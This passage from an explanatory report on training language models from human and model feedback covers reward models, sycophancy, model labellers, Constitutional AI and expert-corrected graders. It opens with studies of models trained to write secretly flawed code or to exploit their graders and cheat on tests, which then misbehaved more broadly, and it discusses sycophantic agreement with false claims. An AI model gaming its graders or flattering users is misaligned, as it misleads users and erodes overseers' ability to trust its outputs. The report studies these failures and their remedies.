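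The same kind of code did not have this effect when the user in each training example had asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of people, and secretly flawed answers are evidence of a malicious person, whereas a helpful teacher might write flawed code on request.

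Højmark and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which training models to exploit their graders similarly increased misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. They also applied their own method to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had already learned to cheat on tests. Switching its beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

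A remedy called *inoculation prompting* follows from the result about openly requested flaws. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model is obeying the user when it behaves badly. The developer leaves out the instruction when people use the model. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial solution and cite a 2026 study in which unwanted behaviour still spread.

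These experiments used large sets of consistently bad examples, so they do not show that a few careless demonstrations would corrupt a model. The earlier experiment with wrong arithmetic suggests that ordinary mistakes can be fairly harmless when later training corrects them.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If labellers prefer an unwanted kind of answer, a more accurate reward model will only reproduce their preference more faithfully. If the reward model scores such answers higher but labellers don't prefer them, improving the reward model should help. If the pretrained model already gives such answers, changing the comparison data may not be enough.

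In Stiennon and colleagues' experiment, people judged the shortened summaries more favourably than the reward model did, so the excess preference for length came from the reward model. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1%, and doubling its size raised it by about 1.8%, so scale alone improves it slowly. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models, which reduces the effect of errors peculiar to one model but won't remove a bias that they all learned from the same labellers.

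Changing how a score combines its parts can help more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* grouped rubric criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the appropriateness of the medical answers from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing their coverage of the rubric, though appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Increasing the drift penalty restored appropriateness only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model learning, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like stopping training early.

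To reduce the effect of biases in human judgement, developers can give labellers more time and a way to check facts, or ask people other than the prompt's author to judge the answers. They can also correct a known bias afterwards. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty on agreement with false claims that would keep training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where agreement scored 0.1 too high, the penalty would be 0.1, and the model would still agree 20% of the time. The researchers did not train a model this way, and the method needs a program that can reliably recognise agreement, even when the user only implies a view.

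When a behaviour comes from pretraining or demonstrations, Yang and colleagues recommend changing the data used at those stages, though they did not test this. Later training can also reduce the behaviour. In their results, preference training lowered the rate at which Tülu 3 abandoned correct answers from 51% to 45%, and SmolLM3's rate from 53% to 48%. Yao and colleagues tested several models, including Qwen2.5 Instruct, which gave up nearly all of its least certain answers when a user suggested a wrong alternative, but only about a quarter of its most certain ones. It kept its most certain answers more often than its pretrained version did.

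## Using models to extend or replace human judgement

Giving labellers more time and better ways to check facts makes their judgements more accurate but also scarcer, and training uses up judgements quickly. Ye and Benton trained a small model to write short stories, using a stronger language model in place of an expert to score every attempt. The run took roughly 100,000 scores. The model wrote 64 stories at each step, and the next step couldn't begin until all 64 had scores. A person who spent ten minutes on each story would need more than ten hours per step and about 17,000 hours for the whole run, which is around nine years of full-time work.

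Developers therefore use models for some of the judging. A model can label data using written guidelines, compare answers against written principles, or grade answers with occasional corrections from experts.

### Labelling under written guidelines

The simplest approach replaces the human labeller with a model and keeps the guidelines. Experts define the labels, try them out on a small sample and rewrite the rules they found hard to apply. A program then gives the model the guidelines and one text at a time, and the model returns a label for each. Before relying on the results, the experts compare the model's labels with their own.

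*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares language models with human annotators on one question from each of 14 political science studies, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric. The three researchers labelled 100 texts per study, and 13 language models labelled them using the same guidelines. On the seven questions where the researchers agreed with each other most, their agreement averaged 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the researchers' alpha was only 0.28, and the same models scored 0.29 to 0.44. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers less than the models did.

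The models also had trouble with the same texts as people. On the first seven questions, they matched a researcher's label about 89% of the time when the other two researchers agreed, and 66% when those two disagreed. So a mismatch between a model and one labeller is weak evidence that the model is wrong. When the researchers wrote clearer guidelines for one question, their agreement with each other rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models came close to that. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

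The comparison holds the models to a fairly low standard. The researchers had no training in the tasks and didn't discuss difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably have agreed more. They also drafted the guidelines with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models in the test, which may have made the guidelines easier for models to follow.

Disagreement between models can show experts which guidelines need work. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions under an early set of guidelines. They measured disagreement about each remark as

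$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *p*_c is the share that chose label *c*. With six models, *D* is 0 if they all agree, 0.39 if they split three to three, and 1 if they all choose different labels. Two experts labelled some of the remarks the models disagreed on most and explained their reasons. A model then used those explanations to rewrite the guidelines.

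The models' combined labels matched the experts' on 64.9% of 4,032 other remarks under the new guidelines, compared with 57.8% under guidelines that the same experts had revised by hand over six months. The new method took each expert about three hours, but they had already spent those six months studying the data, so a newcomer might need longer. The results barely improved when the experts edited a model's proposed revisions instead of explaining their own labels.

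A model can also write the criteria from examples that people have labelled. In *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions*, Rotman, Kopilov and colleagues (2026) had models write criteria from up to 100 labelled excerpts from sales calls. Using the criteria in place of the excerpts reduced the number of tokens by 99% and improved a standard measure of classification by up to 7%. People can also read and correct written criteria more easily than whatever a model infers from the excerpts.

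### What average agreement hides

A model can agree with people about as often as they agree with each other and still miss distinctions they find clear. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model labelled how chat models treated a claim after a user disputed it. With four possible labels, its kappa with an expert was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two experts. Yet where both experts chose the same label, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. When the only two labels were keeping and dropping the claim, it matched them 85.2% of the time.

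A model that checks people's labels can make the opposite mistake and overrule a reasonable minority view. Chochlakis and colleagues put a text and its existing label among the examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. If the model gave a different label, they used that one instead. Models rejected merged labels more often than individual labellers' choices, perhaps because separate votes on each emotion can produce a combination that nobody chose. But the method relies on the model's existing biases, which examples do little to shift, so it might overwrite a correct label from the only person who understood the text.

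Model labels are especially tempting in languages with few labellers, but models are often weaker in those languages too, as the emotion systems' results in Emakhuwa suggest. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes in a prompt can change a model's labels, and that models overlook context when labelling hate speech and sarcasm. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) recommends checking model labels case by case, especially for specialised or subjective tasks. In less-used languages, these checks still require fluent speakers.

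### Comparing answers by written principles

Constitutional AI, published in 2022 by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, replaced human labellers' judgements of harmful answers with a model's. People wrote a short list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer, which the method then applied in two stages.

In the first stage, a model answered prompts likely to draw out harmful replies, criticised each answer against a principle, then rewrote the answer. Suppose the tenant asks for an email that will frighten the landlord, and the model's draft threatens to publish his home address. The model would point out the threat in its critique, and might mention the tenant's legal rights instead in the new version. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers.

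In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a model chose the better one in each pair according to a principle. These choices trained a reward model, and the rest of the process was the same as in RLHF. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

Anthropic has used versions of this method since 2023, and reports that Claude now uses a much longer document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, this document relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some absolute bans, such as one on helping with bioweapons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, so models have also helped write the principles.

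Under this approach, people spend less time choosing between answers and more time writing principles, reading samples of the model's choices, and rewording the principles when those choices look wrong. Each of their decisions, including the mistaken ones, affects far more training data. A labeller can ask what a vague guideline means, but a model may misapply it in the same way across thousands of comparisons before anyone notices.

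### A grader that experts correct

Principles are less useful for qualities that experts can recognise but struggle to define, such as good storytelling. For these, experts can teach a grading model by commenting on particular answers. Ye and Benton tested this on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for the best first experiment in proposed research projects on making AI systems behave as people intend.

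No human experts took part. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert on stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the expert on research plans. For each answer, the stand-in wrote a detailed critique and gave a score out of 100. The grader was a copy of the weaker model that wrote the answers. Training followed a loop:

1. The expert critiques a batch of answers, and the researchers use the critiques to teach the grader.
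2. The writing model trains against the grader's scores.
3. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, or when checks by the expert show that the answers are getting worse.
4. The expert critiques fresh answers, the researchers update the grader, and training resumes.

Stopping limits over-optimisation, which Ye and Benton found difficult to reverse. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved:

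$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s - s_0}{s_{\max} - s_0}$$

Here *s*₀ is the expert's average score before training, *s* is that average after training with the grader, and *s*_max is that average after training on the expert's own scores throughout. The full improvement was 39 points for stories and 18 for plans, so recovering 80% on stories meant a gain of about 31 points.

| How the grader learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
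|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics or examples in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For research plans, adding expert guidance to the grader's prompt did not improve its grading. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance. Fine-tuning worked much better but still needed a lot of expert time. Even the version that needed the least began with 3,000 critiques and used 1,500 more at each update, because starting with a small number made the grader agree with the expert less. If each critique took a person half an hour, the first 3,000 would take 1,500 hours.

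The fresh feedback was important, apparently because a grader needs examples of the kinds of stories that appear later in training. When Ye and Benton restarted the story training with graders from different rounds, the second and third graders could recover the full improvement, but the first, which had learned only from critiques of the untrained model's stories, could not. Graders also learned as much from critiques alone as from critiques with scores, which is useful because people find it hard to score consistently.

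Comments can also guide the writing model directly. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a model write an answer, read a judging model's comments and answer again. They then trained the model using the scores of both answers. Across ten tests of imitating human behaviour, this method averaged 0.726, compared with 0.678 for training on scores alone, though it did worse on two of the ten.

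Ye and Benton's percentages measure how well a weaker model can learn a stronger model's preferences. A full recovery means that Claude Opus scored the results as highly as those from direct training, which is little evidence of what human readers would think. Repeated scores for the same story varied by only about 4 or 5 points, whereas several human experts might want quite different stories. The experiment also covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method.

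### Judges that favour their own style

Grading models tend to favour answers like their own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that a simple comparison can confuse this bias with real differences in quality, since a model that prefers its own answers may just write better ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even when not told who wrote it. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. The bias was about as strong for answers from other models in the same family.

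In training, such a bias could reward a model for sounding like its grader. In Ye and Benton's research-planning task, the writer, the grader and the stand-in expert were all Claude models, so the results could partly reflect their shared preferences.

Using several different models as judges helps less than one might expect. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, while each paper's top-rated human reviewer scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, which may have raised their scores by leaving out minor points. The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two people, so a panel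 of models would bring fewer separate points of view than a panel of people.

Reading a model's critique may also make people's judgements more alike. In a tiny trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6 after reading the same AI critique of it. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8.

### Helping people judge

A model can support labellers instead of replacing them, by handling the easy cases and helping with the hard ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. Paid labellers and a model with a search engine judged whether each sentence was accurate. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the labellers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. The researchers therefore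 used the labellers' verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest.

| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One labeller, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority of labellers | 80.6% |
| Model | 87.7% |
| Model, with labellers judging the uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with labellers seeing evidence the model had found | 91.3% |

Showing labellers search results and quotations made them more accurate when the model's own verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict helped more when the model was right, but when it was wrong, labellers were less accurate than with no help. As labellers gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and seeing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made labellers less accurate overall.

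Results were weaker across a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) combined judgements from people and GPT-5-mini on questions about subjects including specialist knowledge, long texts and deception. The combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because they adopted correct suggestions. They didn't become significantly better at catching its mistakes. These were online participants, so specialists might have done better.

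Model-written critiques have a similar record. OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) found more bugs in code than individual human reviewers did. People working with it reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did alone but, as Jain and colleagues note, couldn't improve on its overall performance. Jain and colleagues also tried a form of debate, in which labellers saw arguments for opposite verdicts, but it made no measurable difference to the labellers' accuracy. Earlier studies found that debate helps only when the debaters know something that the judge doesn't.

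Experts can miss mistakes in a model's grading too, which matters if their main job is to check it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed a model's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained deliberate errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

### Answers that experts cannot judge

A grader that learns from experts also learns their blind spots, as some translation estimators may have done with literal wording.

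However, a model trained on human judgement can learn to do things its judges can't, as the simulated robot's backflips showed. Models can also raise points that people miss. In the study by Kim and colleagues, about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms didn't resemble anything in the human reviews.

The limit is more serious when experts can't tell which answer is better, a case that Ye and Benton's method doesn't address. Even specialists' verdicts on research can be unreliable. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Both times, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A model trained on one committee's decisions would learn from judgements that were partly due to chance.

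One response is to split a hard question into parts that people can judge. Xu and colleagues had a model do this and ask people about the parts where it was unsure. In small samples, people's accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and 18 on difficult academic questions, but it did not rise on detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

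A critic may also help with a problem it can't solve. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a stronger model revised its answers to difficult science questions after reading a weaker model's critiques. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts was right rose more, from 83.8% to 90.4%, but someone would still have to recognise the right answer.

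Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary because they are by definition the best judges of their own preferences. But someone can know what they want without knowing whether an answer will achieve it. The tenant wants a working boiler but may not know whether a polite reminder or a legal threat is more likely to get it repaired.
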